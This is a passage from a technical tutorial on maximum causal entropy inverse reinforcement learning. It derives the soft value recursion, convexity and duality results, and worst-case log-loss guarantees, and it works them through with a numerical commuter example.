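The observer maximises the corresponding causal entropy, H(A||O). The observer first averages over the car's hidden condition to compute the probability of each next observation and the expected features, both given the history. The problem then has the same form as before, with histories in place of states.

The whole history matters because the latest observation rarely contains everything the mechanic has learned. A working battery means more if the mechanic has already ruled out the starter. The method therefore assumes perfect recall, which means that whatever the agent observed at earlier decisions is still available later, unless it has become irrelevant. This can require a lot of computation, since ten possible actions with two results each produce 3.2 million histories after five steps.

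The observer also has to know what the agent knew at each decision. If the commuter hears a traffic report before leaving home, the choice of road can depend on the jam, so the report belongs among the observations. An observer who doesn't know about the report will misjudge the commuter. The records might reveal the mistake, because the back road would be jammed on fewer than half of the mornings when the commuter takes it.

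Noise in the observer's records is a separate problem, because the agent may have clearly seen what the observer recorded badly. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) extends the causal method to this case using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing data and refitting the model.

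## The entropy-regularised policy and its backward recursion

Causal entropy defines which uncertainty the observer counts. Among the policies that match the observed averages, the observer then finds the one with the most causal entropy. This policy has a simple form, and the observer can compute it by working backwards from the last decision.

### The optimisation problem

The unknowns are the action probabilities π_t(a|s), one for each time step t, state s and action a. The observer knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E, and solves:

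maximise H(A||S) = E[−Σ log π_t(A_t|S_t)]

subject to E[Σ f(S_t, A_t)] = μ_E, and Σ_a π_t(a|s) = 1 for every t and s.

The expectations are over the trajectories that the policy and the dynamics produce together. Ziebart and colleagues start from a more general problem, in which each action may depend on the whole history. They assume that features add up over time steps and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Under these assumptions, the past affects future features only through the current state, so the best policy depends only on the current state and the time.

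Some goals depend on history, such as touching a red tile before a blue one. The observer must then include the relevant history in the state, but including all of it makes the number of states grow exponentially with episode length. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) handles yes-or-no goals of this kind with binary decision diagrams, which store logical functions compactly. Its diagram grows only linearly with episode length.

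### Setting the derivative to zero

As with the loaded die, the method attaches a multiplier to each constraint. The vector θ has one multiplier for each feature, and ν_t(s) is the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities in state s at time t add up to 1. The Lagrangian is

L(π, θ) = H(A||S) + θ·(E[Σ f] − μ_E) + Σ ν_t(s) (Σ_a π_t(a|s) − 1).

Gleave and Toyer work out its derivative with respect to a single probability π_t(a|s). Changing this probability makes a difference only when the agent reaches state s at time t, which happens with some probability ρ_t(s). The derivative is

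ν_t(s) − ρ_t(s) × (1 + log π_t(a|s) − θ·f(s,a) − E[L_t | s,a]),

where L_t is the sum of θ·f − log π over all the steps after t. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by ρ_t(s) gives

log π_t(a|s) = θ·f(s,a) + E[L_t | s,a] − (1 − ν_t(s)/ρ_t(s)).

If Q_t(s,a) denotes the first two terms on the right and V_t(s) denotes the bracket, then log π = Q − V. Because V_t(s) is the same for every action, the probabilities sum to 1 only if V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s,a).

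The sum over later steps also simplifies. The expected contribution from the next state onwards is the average of Q_t+1 − log π_t+1 over the actions available there. Since log π = Q − V, each of these differences equals V_t+1. The result is three short equations:

Q_t(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + E[V_t+1(s') | s,a]

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s,a)

π_t(a|s) = exp(Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))

At the last decision there is no later value, so Q is θ·f. The computation starts there and moves back one step at a time, visiting each state and action once per step. Evaluating the formula for log π directly would require listing every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with the horizon.

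### What the terms mean

V is the soft value of a state. Q, the value of taking an action, is the weighted sum of the features it collects now plus the expected V of the next state. Each action's probability under the policy is proportional to exp Q, so an action whose Q is one unit higher than another's in the same state is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

The recursion averages V itself over next states and applies the exponential only to the agent's choices. The 2008 approximation for random environments in effect averaged exp V over next states and then took the logarithm, so it overvalued lucky outcomes.

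If V_t(s) is instead set to the largest Q_t(s,a), the recursion becomes ordinary value iteration, the standard dynamic-programming method for finding an optimal policy. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum, which is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The two are almost equal when one action is far better than the rest, and they differ by log 2 ≈ 0.693 when there are only two actions and they are equally good.

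### The commuter's policy

The weight that reproduces the commuter's on-time average of 0.679 is θ = log 3 = 1.099. Working backwards:

- In a jam, the detour has Q = log 3 and waiting has Q = 0. The soft value is log(3 + 1) = 1.386, and the driver takes the detour with probability 3/4.
- On a clear road there is nothing to choose, so the soft value is just log 3 = 1.099.
- At home, the main road has Q = 0. The back road has Q = ½ log 3 + ½ log 4 = ½ log 12 = 1.242.
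- The soft value at home is log(1 + √12) = 1.496, and the driver takes the back road with probability √12/(1 + √12) = 0.776.

The on-time average is 0.776 × (½ + ½ × 0.75) = 0.679, as required. The choice at home contributes 0.532 nats of causal entropy and the choice in a jam contributes 0.388 × 0.562 = 0.218 nats, for a total of 0.750 nats. The driver from earlier who takes the back road on 80% of mornings has the same on-time average but a causal entropy of 0.746 nats.

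With the same weight, value iteration would set the value of both the jam and home to 1.099, and its policy would take the back road and the detour every time. The soft value at home is higher than the largest reward the driver can earn, because it also includes entropy.

### Reward plus an entropy bonus

For a fixed θ, the Lagrangian is the expected total of θ·f plus the causal entropy, apart from terms that don't depend on the policy. The policy that maximises it is therefore the one that would suit an agent with reward θ·f and a bonus for randomness. This can be checked one state at a time. For any distribution p over the actions in a state,

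Σ_a p(a) Q(s,a) + H(p) = V(s) − D(p‖π),

where D is the relative entropy and π is the policy's distribution in that state. The identity follows from substituting Q = V + log π. Since D is zero only when p equals π, the best choice is π, and it achieves exactly V(s). Applying this from the last step backwards shows that V(s) is the highest attainable total of expected reward and entropy from s onwards. For the commuter, the total at home is 1.099 × 0.679 = 0.746 of reward plus 0.750 of entropy, which equals 1.496.

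The same identity proves that the fitted policy solves the original problem. Any other policy that matches the feature expectations earns the same expected reward under θ. It can't have a higher total of expected reward and entropy than the fitted policy, so it can't have more entropy.

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which trains agents on a known reward, also maximises reward plus entropy. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) shows that in the discounted case the maximum causal entropy policy is the optimal policy of maximum entropy reinforcement learning for the same reward. The two methods include entropy for different reasons. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues write in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) that an entropy term encourages a learning agent to explore and makes it less likely to settle on a poor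 deterministic policy. In the inverse problem, the entropy term represents what the observer doesn't know, and the derivation doesn't assume that the commuter enjoys variety.

Still, the predictions are the same as for an agent that values variety. If θ = 0, so that punctuality is worth nothing, the jam has a soft value of log 2 and the back road has Q = ½ log 2. The back road has probability √2/(1 + √2) ≈ 0.586. It is more likely than the main road only because it may lead to another choice, which would add entropy.

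### Why the multipliers act as reward weights

The term θ·f(s,a) appears in the recursion where the reward appears in value iteration, which is the main reason for interpreting θ as the agent's reward weights. Gleave and Toyer say only that this similarity makes the interpretation "(somewhat) justified". The derivation introduced θ to enforce a constraint and did not assume that the agent maximises anything.

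The multiplier θ is the rate at which the highest attainable causal entropy falls as the required average rises. For the commuter, raising the required on-time average from 0.679 to 0.689 lowers that entropy by about 0.011 nats. Without the constraint, the policy with the highest causal entropy is on time with probability 0.439. The weight θ is positive for a driver who is on time more often than this and negative for one who is on time less often.

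With this reference point, the driver who makes both choices by flipping a coin gets a weight of about −0.32, as if the driver slightly disliked being punctual, even though punctuality has no effect on the choices. The reference point also depends on how the observer lists the available actions.

### Temperature

Many treatments give the entropy bonus an adjustable size. The agent then maximises expected reward plus α times causal entropy, where α is the temperature, and the last two equations become

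V_t(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a)/α) and π_t(a|s) = exp((Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))/α).

At a high temperature, differences in reward matter little and the policy is close to the most random one. As the temperature approaches zero, the softened maximum approaches the ordinary maximum, and the policy approaches an optimal one.

Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged, so only their ratio can be inferred from behaviour. If being on time is worth £10 to the commuter, the fitted policy implies a temperature of £9.10 per nat; if it is worth £2, the temperature is £1.82 per nat. The maximum causal entropy problem fixes α = 1 and lets θ set the scale, so a large θ may mean that the agent cares a lot about the features or that it chooses very consistently. With a single non-negative feature, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call θ the agent's "rationality coefficient", because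 the policy becomes closer to optimal as θ rises.

The commuter's policy changes with θ as follows:

| θ | Probability of back road | Probability of detour in a jam | On-time average | Causal entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.099 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.785 |
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.439 | 0.881 |
| 1.099 | 0.776 | 0.750 | 0.679 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.931 | 0.279 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.026 |

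### Whether the problem is convex

If the problem is convex, a search cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution, and the observer can solve for the multipliers instead of the policy. Whether it is convex depends on the variables used to write it. Gleave and Toyer are right that it "is not convex in general", and Ziebart and colleagues, who use different variables, are also right that the negated objective is convex and the constraints are linear.

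Gleave and Toyer's variables are the probabilities of each action at each step, which for the commuter are *b* and *d*. The on-time constraint, *b* + *bd* = 1.358, contains their product. This makes the problem non-convex, because averaging two permitted solutions can give one that isn't permitted. For example, two of the matching drivers from earlier have *b* = 1 with *d* = 0.358, and *b* = 0.679 with *d* = 1. Averaging their values of *b* and *d* gives a policy that is on time with probability 0.705, above the required 0.679.

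Ziebart and colleagues use the causally conditioned probabilities of whole action sequences as variables. If there is a jam, taking the back road and then a detour has probability *bd*, and taking the back road and then waiting has probability *b*(1 − *d*). The on-time constraint is linear when *bd* is treated as a single variable.

| Policy | *b* | *d* | *bd* | On-time average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
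| First driver | 1 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.679 |
| Second driver | 0.679 | 1 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Averaging *b* and *d* | 0.840 | 0.679 | 0.570 | 0.705 |
| Averaging *b* and *bd* | 0.840 | 0.618 | 0.519 | 0.679 |

The last row describes a commuter who tosses a coin each morning to decide which of the two drivers to imitate. When there is a jam, the commuter is more likely to be imitating the first driver, who uses the back road more often. The probability of a detour is therefore 0.618, closer to the first driver's figure than the simple average of 0.679 is.

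The other constraints are also linear in these variables. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the probability of the back road must be the same whether or not a jam follows. The causal entropy is concave because it is a sum of terms of the form −P log P, each multiplied by a fixed transition probability. Maximising it under linear constraints is therefore a convex problem. Dividing *bd* by *b* then recovers the policy.

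This depends on the entropy being causal. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) notes that maximising an entropy that involves future states is a non-convex problem, even in a Markov decision process. The entropy of the actions given all the states is the entropy of the trajectory minus the entropy of the states, and the difference of two concave functions need not be concave.

*Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Tirinzoni, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the same technique for a known policy and unknown dynamics. Its feature constraints are not convex in the individual transition probabilities, so it optimises over the causally conditioned probabilities of state sequences.

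Listing a probability for every sequence is impractical for long processes. When the features add up over steps and the dynamics are Markov, the problem needs only the probabilities x_t(s,a) of being in state s at time t and taking action a. These probabilities, called occupancy measures, satisfy linear flow equations, since the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there. The feature expectations are linear in the occupancy measures and the causal entropy is concave in them, so the problem is again convex. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves, for a related constrained problem, that a strictly convex objective in these variables has a unique solution whenever some policy satisfies the constraints.

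### Strong duality and deterministic behaviour

Once the recursion has found the best policy for a given θ, the value of the Lagrangian is

g(θ) = V(start) − θ·μ_E,

where V(start) is the soft value of the starting state. For every θ, g(θ) is at least as large as the highest causal entropy that any matching policy can have. The commuter's g is 0.881 at θ = 0, 0.825 at θ = 2 and 0.750 at θ = log 3. The last is its minimum, and it equals the causal entropy of the fitted policy. Strong duality is this equality between the lowest value of g and the highest attainable entropy. It lets the observer search over one weight per feature, instead of over a probability for every state and action.

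Ziebart and colleagues obtain strong duality from Slater's condition, a standard test for convex problems. Here, the condition means that some policy must achieve the required averages while giving every action a positive probability.

The first part can fail by chance in a small sample. Suppose the observer also records how often the driver finds the back road clear. No policy can make this happen on more than half of mornings on average, but in a sample of ten mornings it might well happen on six. No policy then matches the data, and g falls without limit. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by also using the known dynamics to compute the demonstrator's averages, so each morning on the back road counts as half a clear road.

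The second part fails for a driver who is always on time. The only matching policy always takes the back road and every detour, so it gives the other actions zero probability. The recursion never produces a zero probability, because the exponential of a finite number is positive. As the weight θ rises, the policy approaches perfect punctuality and g approaches zero, the correct entropy, but no finite weight reaches these limits. A driver who is on time on 99% of mornings has a weight of about 5.0, and each further tenfold reduction in the share of late mornings adds about 2.3.

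The usual remedy is to allow the averages to differ slightly from their targets. If the on-time average only has to be within 0.01 of 1, the weight for the perfectly punctual driver is again about 5.0. Tirinzoni and colleagues point out that slack in the constraints is equivalent to a penalty on large multipliers. The size of the weight then depends on the observer's tolerance as well as the driver's behaviour.

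Deterministic behaviour doesn't always produce infinite weights. A driver who always takes the back road and always waits in jams is on time on half of mornings, and many random policies achieve the same average. The fitted weight is only 0.28, and the predicted policy takes the back road with probability 0.64 and the detour with probability 0.57. The observer misses the driver's habit because the single feature doesn't record it. With a separate feature for every state and action, the averages would reflect the habit and the weights would diverge.

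Whether the method gives finite weights depends on whether the feature averages lie at the edge of what policies can achieve. An agent that is exactly optimal for a reward linear in the features is always at this edge, unless every policy earns the same reward, because no policy can have a higher weighted total. The method therefore gives finite weights to agents that are not exactly optimal, while for exactly optimal agents only the direction of the weights can converge.

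### Processes without a fixed end

A process that never ends has no last decision from which to start the backward recursion, and its total entropy is usually infinite. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, add that the distribution over whole paths becomes ill-defined, so an observer can't maximise entropy over path probabilities. They instead follow Zhou and colleagues (2018), who extended the causal method to infinite horizons by working with policies and occupancy measures.

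With a discount factor γ below 1, later features and later entropy count for less, and the best policy no longer depends on the time step. The recursion becomes a pair of equations that Q and V must satisfy together:

Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + γE[V(s') | s,a] and V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

The observer can start with any guess for V and apply the equations repeatedly. A softened maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so with discounting, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This makes the update a contraction, so the equations have exactly one solution. With γ = 0.9, 66 passes reduce the error at least a thousandfold.

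*Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this discounted recursion but introduces it by assuming that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. That assumption agrees with the recursion only when the dynamics are deterministic.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe discounting as a 1 − γ chance, at each step, of moving to a sink state where the agent earns no more reward. The sink must also offer no choices, or the agent would collect an entropy bonus there forever.

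Some applications have no natural discount factor, and the relevant quantity is the long-run average per step. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, from June 2026, treats this case for one member of a very large population whose overall behaviour stays constant. The soft values then satisfy

η + V(s) = log Σ_a exp(r(s,a) + E[V(s') | s,a]),

where the constant η, called the gain, is the average reward plus entropy per step. The reward r contains the weighted features and an additional multiplier for each state, which keeps the frequency of that state equal to its frequency in the observed population. For a commuter who faces the same choices every day, the gain per morning would be 1.496, the soft value at home.

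Without discounting, errors need not shrink, and adding a constant to every V leaves the equation true. The paper restores the contraction by assuming the next-state probabilities have a common part, shared by all states and actions. Suppose every action in every state has at least a 5% chance of leading to one particular state. This 5% contributes the same amount to every Q, so the observer can subtract it from the dynamics without changing the policy. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.95, which acts as a discount factor.

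For rewards linear in a finite set of features, the paper also proves that there is no duality gap and that, for any finite multipliers, the best occupancy measure gives every state and action a positive probability. Its proof that gradient descent converges assumes that finite multipliers minimise the dual. But the paper's demonstrator is exactly optimal, so a matching policy can use every action only if all actions are equally good in every state. Otherwise, the multipliers diverge, as they do for the perfectly punctual driver.

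For continuous states and actions, an integral replaces the sum over actions. Ziebart and colleagues give a closed-form solution when the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and the reward is quadratic.

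## Why the policy minimises worst-case log-loss over whole sequences

The fitted policy has more causal entropy than any other policy that matches the observed features. For the loaded die, the distribution with the most entropy also had the lowest worst-case expected log-loss, because its expected log-loss was the same for every die with the known average. The fitted policy likewise minimises worst-case log-loss over sequences of decisions, although the proof needs an extra step to deal with chance events.

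### The theorem

The result is Theorem 3 in the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues. The predictor chooses q, which gives a probability for each action given the states and actions so far. Nature chooses P, the policy that the agent really follows. The predictor's loss is the sum of the log-losses of all the agent's actions, averaged over trajectories. According to the theorem, the maximum causal entropy policy is the q that solves

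min_q max_P E_P[−log q(A||S)].

Nature may choose any policy with the observed feature expectations μ_E. The policy may depend on the whole history, or the agent may pick one of several policies at random each morning. Nature can't change the dynamics or the distribution of starting states, and the predictor knows both. As with the die, the predictor may choose any q.

The formula in the 2010 paper omits the minus sign. This is clearly a slip, because without the sign the predictor would minimise the probability of what the agent does. Chen and Ziebart include the sign when they state the corresponding result for unknown dynamics and a known policy, and they call the quantity "causal log loss".

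### The proof

Let π be the policy from the backward recursion, with weights θ that make it match μ_E. Since log π = Q − V, the log-loss of a single action is

−log π_t(a|s) = V_t(s) − θ·f(s,a) − E[V_t+1(s') | s,a],

where V is zero after the last decision.

Now add this up over all the steps and average over the trajectories of any permitted agent P. The next state follows the known dynamics whatever the agent's policy is. The average of the last term at step t is therefore the average of V_t+1 over the states that the agent actually reaches at step t + 1. This cancels the first term of the next step's log-loss. After all these cancellations, only the first V and the features remain:

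E_P[−log π(A||S)] = E[V_1(S_1)] − θ·μ_E.

The right-hand side does not depend on P, so π is an equaliser, which means its expected log-loss is the same for every permitted agent. One permitted agent is π itself, and the expected log-loss in that case is the causal entropy of π, H\*. The expected loss is therefore H\* for every permitted agent.

Suppose the predictor chooses some other q. Nature can reply with π, and the expected loss is then

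H\* + Σ E_π[D(π_t ‖ q_t)],

where D compares the two sets of action probabilities at each decision. The sum is zero only if q agrees with π after every history that can occur under π. Because π gives every action a positive probability, this includes every history that the dynamics allow. Any prediction that differs from π after one of these histories thus has a worst case above H\*, which completes the proof.

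Unlike the telescoping proof, Chen and Ziebart's argument swaps the order of the minimum and the maximum. It then uses the fact that the best prediction of a known process is a copy of it. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sketch the same argument for a broader class of entropies. The swap requires a loss that is concave in nature's choice. The loss is concave if nature chooses the causally conditioned probabilities of whole action sequences, but not if it chooses the probability of each action separately, as in Mai and colleagues' sketch.

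### Checking the commuter

The commuter's fitted policy takes the back road with probability 0.776 and detours around a jam with probability 0.75. Its log-loss on each kind of morning is:

| Morning | On time? | Log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | No | 1.496 |
| Back road, clear | Yes | 0.254 |
| Back road, jam, detour | Yes | 0.541 |
| Back road, jam, wait | No | 1.640 |

For the die, the log-loss depended only on the number of spots, but here two mornings with the same feature value can have different losses. The soft value is 1.386 for a jam and 1.099 for a clear road, so finding a jam adds 0.144 to the morning's loss and finding a clear road subtracts 0.144. These amounts cancel on average for every driver, because no driver knows about the jam before choosing a road.

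Each driver in the next table is on time with probability 0.679. The "tuned" predictor uses the exact policy of the driver who always detours. The "hedged" predictor is the same except that it assigns a 1% probability to waiting in a jam.

| True driver | Driver's own entropy | Maximum causal entropy | Coin flips | Tuned | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back road 67.9%, always detours | 0.628 | 0.750 | 0.928 | 0.628 | 0.631 |
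| Back road always, detours 35.8% | 0.326 | 0.750 | 1.040 | infinite | 1.867 |
| Back road 80%, detours 69.75% | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.970 | infinite | 1.097 |
| Maximum causal entropy policy | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.962 | infinite | 1.005 |

Tuning the prediction to the first driver reduces log-loss by 0.122 nats a morning if the guess is right, but makes the loss infinite for any driver who sometimes waits.

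Flipping a coin at each decision is not an equaliser, unlike the uniform prediction for the die. Drivers make more decisions when they take the back road, so the coin-flipping predictor has a higher total log-loss on drivers who take it more often.

Ziebart and colleagues note that maximising other entropies doesn't give this guarantee. For the commuter, the policy with the highest conditional entropy has a worst-case loss of about 1.64 nats, and the one with the highest whole-trajectory entropy has a worst-case loss of about 0.83 nats. In both cases, the loss is highest for a driver who always detours.

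### Averages from a limited sample

The theorem assumes the observer knows the agent's true feature expectations. If the driver's true on-time average is m, the fitted policy's expected loss is 1.496 − 1.099m. After 100 mornings, the standard error of the observed average is about 0.047, so the loss could easily be 0.05 nats higher or lower than the theorem's value of 0.750.

We can fix this by letting nature choose any policy whose averages are within some tolerance of the observed ones. Chen and Ziebart set the tolerance from the sample size and expert knowledge. With a tolerance of 0.1, the commuter's true average could be anything from 0.579 to 0.779, and a range built this way includes the true average in about 97% of samples of 100 mornings. The policy with the most causal entropy in this larger set has an average of 0.579 and a weight of 0.636. Its expected loss is 0.837 nats if the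 commuter's true average is 0.579, and lower if the true average is higher. The original policy's expected loss could be as high as 0.860 nats in the same range.

With a single feature, relaxing the constraint changes the prediction only slightly, and its main benefit is a bound the observer can rely on. The risk of fitting noise is much greater with many features and few demonstrations. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) proves performance guarantees for many ways of relaxing the constraints in the single-outcome case.

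An error in the promised loss also overstates how much the prediction suffers. If the driver is less punctual than the sample suggested, part of the extra loss is unavoidable, because a less punctual driver is harder to predict. The rest is the excess over the loss from the best possible weight. For the commuter, this excess averages about 0.005 nats after 100 mornings and 0.0005 after 1,000. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the excess generally shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrated trajectories. Their result holds even if no reward in the assumed class describes the agent exactly and the demonstrations don't cover every state.

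A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if the observer sometimes loses sight of the agent. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* shows that the "observed" averages then depend on the model the observer uses to fill the gaps. The set of permitted agents is no longer fixed before the game starts, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

### Wrong dynamics

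The telescoping works only if the next states follow the observer's model. Otherwise, each step leaves a remainder equal to the difference between the true average of V over the next states and the average the model predicts.

Suppose the back road is jammed on 80% of mornings but the observer still believes the figure is 50%. The driver's on-time average is again 0.679. The fitted policy is the same as before, but its expected loss is now 0.750 + 0.086*b*, where *b* is the probability of taking the back road. The loss is 0.809 nats for a driver who always detours and 0.836 for one who always takes the back road, so it exceeds the supposed guarantee and differs between drivers. In general, the remainder at each step is at most half the spread of V across next states times the total difference in transition probabilities. These remainders can add up over a long trajectory.

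The dynamics can also change between observation and prediction, and the guarantee covers only the conditions in which the observer measured the averages. If the observer learns about the new jams and recomputes the policy with the old weight, the model of the dynamics is correct, but the driver's average under the new conditions is unknown. The log-loss is then 0.818 nats for a driver who takes the back road on 67.9% of mornings and always detours, and 1.029 nats for one who always takes the back road and detours around 35.8% of jams.

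Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study the effect of wrong dynamics on an imitator's reward, though not on log-loss. The imitator matches how often the expert visits each state, but the two act under different dynamics. Let d be the largest total difference in next-state probabilities for any state and action. Compared with an imitator whose expert acts under the imitator's own dynamics, the mismatch changes the total reward by at most

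γ|R|_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where |R|_max is the size of the largest reward. With γ = 0.9, moving 1% of the probability from one next state to another gives d = 0.02 and a bound of 1.8 times the largest reward. The most that any policy could earn is ten times the largest reward. Viano and colleagues describe the bound as tight, but in the example they give, the loss is only a tenth of the bound at this discount factor.

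Sometimes no policy can match the expert. Viano and colleagues give a test for this based on the rank of a matrix, and state that a matching policy exists exactly when the test succeeds. However, the test doesn't check that the action probabilities are non-negative. Suppose an action always reaches the goal for the expert but only 90% of the time for the imitator. To match an expert who always reaches the goal, the imitator would have to take this action with probability 1.11 and the alternative with probability −0.11. These numbers satisfy the equations, so the test succeeds even though no such policy exists.

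The robust algorithm trains the imitator against an opponent that takes control at each step with a small probability and makes the worst available move. The tests used four grid worlds and a fifth with coloured objects placed at random. As the mismatch grew, the standard method collected less reward, while the robust version stayed close to an ideal policy that knew the true reward. When the mismatch was small, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse. The main comparison used the best of four opponent strengths for the robust method, and an imitator that doesn't know the size of the mismatch couldn't choose that strength so easily.

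### Missing features

The log-loss guarantee still holds when the observer leaves out a feature. Even if the real driver also cares about petrol, the driver still matches the on-time average, so the expected loss is still 0.750 nats. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal reward can fail in this case, which is a reason to prefer log-loss to reward as a goal.

A missing feature weakens the observer's guarantee. If the observer also recorded how often the driver takes the back road, the two averages would determine the whole policy. The guaranteed loss would then fall to the driver's own entropy, which is 0.628 nats for the driver who always detours and 0.326 nats for the one who always takes the back road.

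In a route-choice example from Mai and colleagues, three equally good routes lead to a destination, but two of them follow the same road until a trivial fork near the end. The standard method gives each route a probability of 1/3. A traveller who sees only two options would take the separate route half the time and each of the two overlapping routes a quarter of the time. For this traveller, equal probabilities give an expected log-loss of 1.099 nats, compared with 1.040 for the traveller's actual probabilities.

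To fix this, they weight the log-loss differently in different states, using weights learned from the data. A weight near zero at the fork gives the expected probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter. The worst-case guarantee then applies to the weighted loss, so mistakes at the fork hardly count. The observer could also keep ordinary log-loss and add the share of trips on the separate road as a feature, which gives the same three probabilities.

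An observer who doesn't know which features matter can use a much larger set. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) replaces a short list of features with a reward function from a large space defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between situations. But Chen and Ziebart warn that too many constraints lead to overfitting when data are limited, and that constraints that are too loose lead to poor predictions.

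### Other measures of loss

The guarantee doesn't carry over to other losses. Suppose the observer only wants to guess which road the commuter will take. Under the fitted policy's probabilities, the best guess is the back road every day, which would be wrong on 22.4% of mornings. For the driver who always detours, the same guess is wrong on 32.1% of mornings. It is still the best guess against the worst case, but the observer can't rely on the 22.4% estimate.

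*Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2018) adapts the method to the Brier score. It replaces causal entropy with causal Tsallis entropy, ½E[Σ(1 − π(A_t|S_t))], with later steps discounted. The policy that maximises this entropy also minimises the worst-case Brier score. The theorem as printed applies the feature constraint to the predictor, but the argument works only if the constraint applies to nature.

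The telescoping proof also works with halved Brier scores and a new formula for V. As with log-loss, an action's score is exactly V − Q if the policy sometimes takes it. If the action has probability zero, its score is at most V − Q. The total score therefore never exceeds the guaranteed amount, although it may now differ between agents.

For the commuter without discounting, the Tsallis policy takes the back road with probability 0.773 and the detour with probability 0.758, close to the log-loss figures. The two methods differ more at the extremes. The Tsallis policy is perfectly punctual once the weight reaches 1, while the log-loss policy is not perfectly punctual at any finite weight. Lee and colleagues see the ability to give some actions zero probability as an advantage when there are many actions, because the standard policy gives some probability to every action, including those the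 expert never takes.

In 2016, Chen, Monfort and colleagues in Ziebart's group extended the game to a wider class of losses that add up over time steps, such as the distance between an imitator and a demonstrator, in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*. The imitator chooses a policy to minimise the loss, while an adversary chooses the demonstrator that maximises it among those that match the observed features. The imitator and demonstrator may have different dynamics, as when a robot imitates a slower one that can walk over barriers. If there is at least a 95% chance that the adversary's permitted set includes the true demonstrator, there is at most a 5% chance that the imitator's expected loss exceeds the value of the game.

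On simulated grids of several sizes and noise levels, the adversarial method stayed closer to the demonstrator than maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrations score well above the alternatives. The adversarial method also learned to pan a camera at high-school basketball games from 23 recordings of a human operator, and it had smaller errors on 23 further recordings than three regression models. Neither experiment included maximum causal entropy, so the results don't show how much an observer gains by fitting the loss that matters instead of log-loss.

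The equilibrium of this game mixes deterministic policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states and the horizon. Five years later, in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang rewrote the game as a convex problem over the probability of each state and action at each step, whose size grows only in proportion to the horizon. They also show that using log-loss in their framework gives maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Because their predictor assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, the result is the 2008 formula, which agrees with the causal policy only when the dynamics are deterministic.

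## Log-loss as the description length of behaviour

With base-2 logarithms, the log-loss of a forecast of the commuter's behaviour is the number of bits that someone using the forecast needs to record what the commuter did. The worst-case guarantee on log-loss therefore also applies to the length of that record.

### Code lengths and probabilities

A code assigns each possible outcome its own string of bits, called a code word. In a prefix code, no code word is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each code word ends. For example, the strings 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, but 0, 01 and 11 do not, because 0 is the beginning of 01.

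The Kraft inequality limits how short the words of a prefix code can be. If L(x) is the number of bits in the word for outcome x, then

Σ 2^−L(x) ≤ 1.

This holds because an endless sequence of fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, starts with a particular L-bit word with probability 2^−L. It can't start with two different words of a prefix code, so the probabilities of the code's words add up to at most 1. Conversely, any lengths that satisfy the inequality are the word lengths of some prefix code.

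In a prefix code, a short codeword for one outcome forces longer codewords for others, just as a high probability for one outcome leaves less for the rest. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (Grünwald, 2008) describes this correspondence. Every prefix code with codeword lengths L(x) defines probabilities 2^−L(x), which may add up to less than 1. Conversely, every distribution q has a prefix code whose lengths are −log₂ q(x), rounded up to whole bits.

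The rounding can lengthen the message considerably when there are few options. A choice between two roads takes at least one bit if the sender codes it separately, even if the driver nearly always picks the same road. Permuter and colleagues show that, for the best code of this kind, the average excess over the entropy is at most the probability of the most likely option plus 0.086 bits, and never more than one bit per choice. For a commuter who follows the fitted policy, separate code words take 1.388 bits a morning, while the causal entropy is 1.082 bits.

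### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding avoids most of the rounding by giving the whole record a single code word. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first choices in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part for the choice the driver made, and divides that part in the same way for the next choice.

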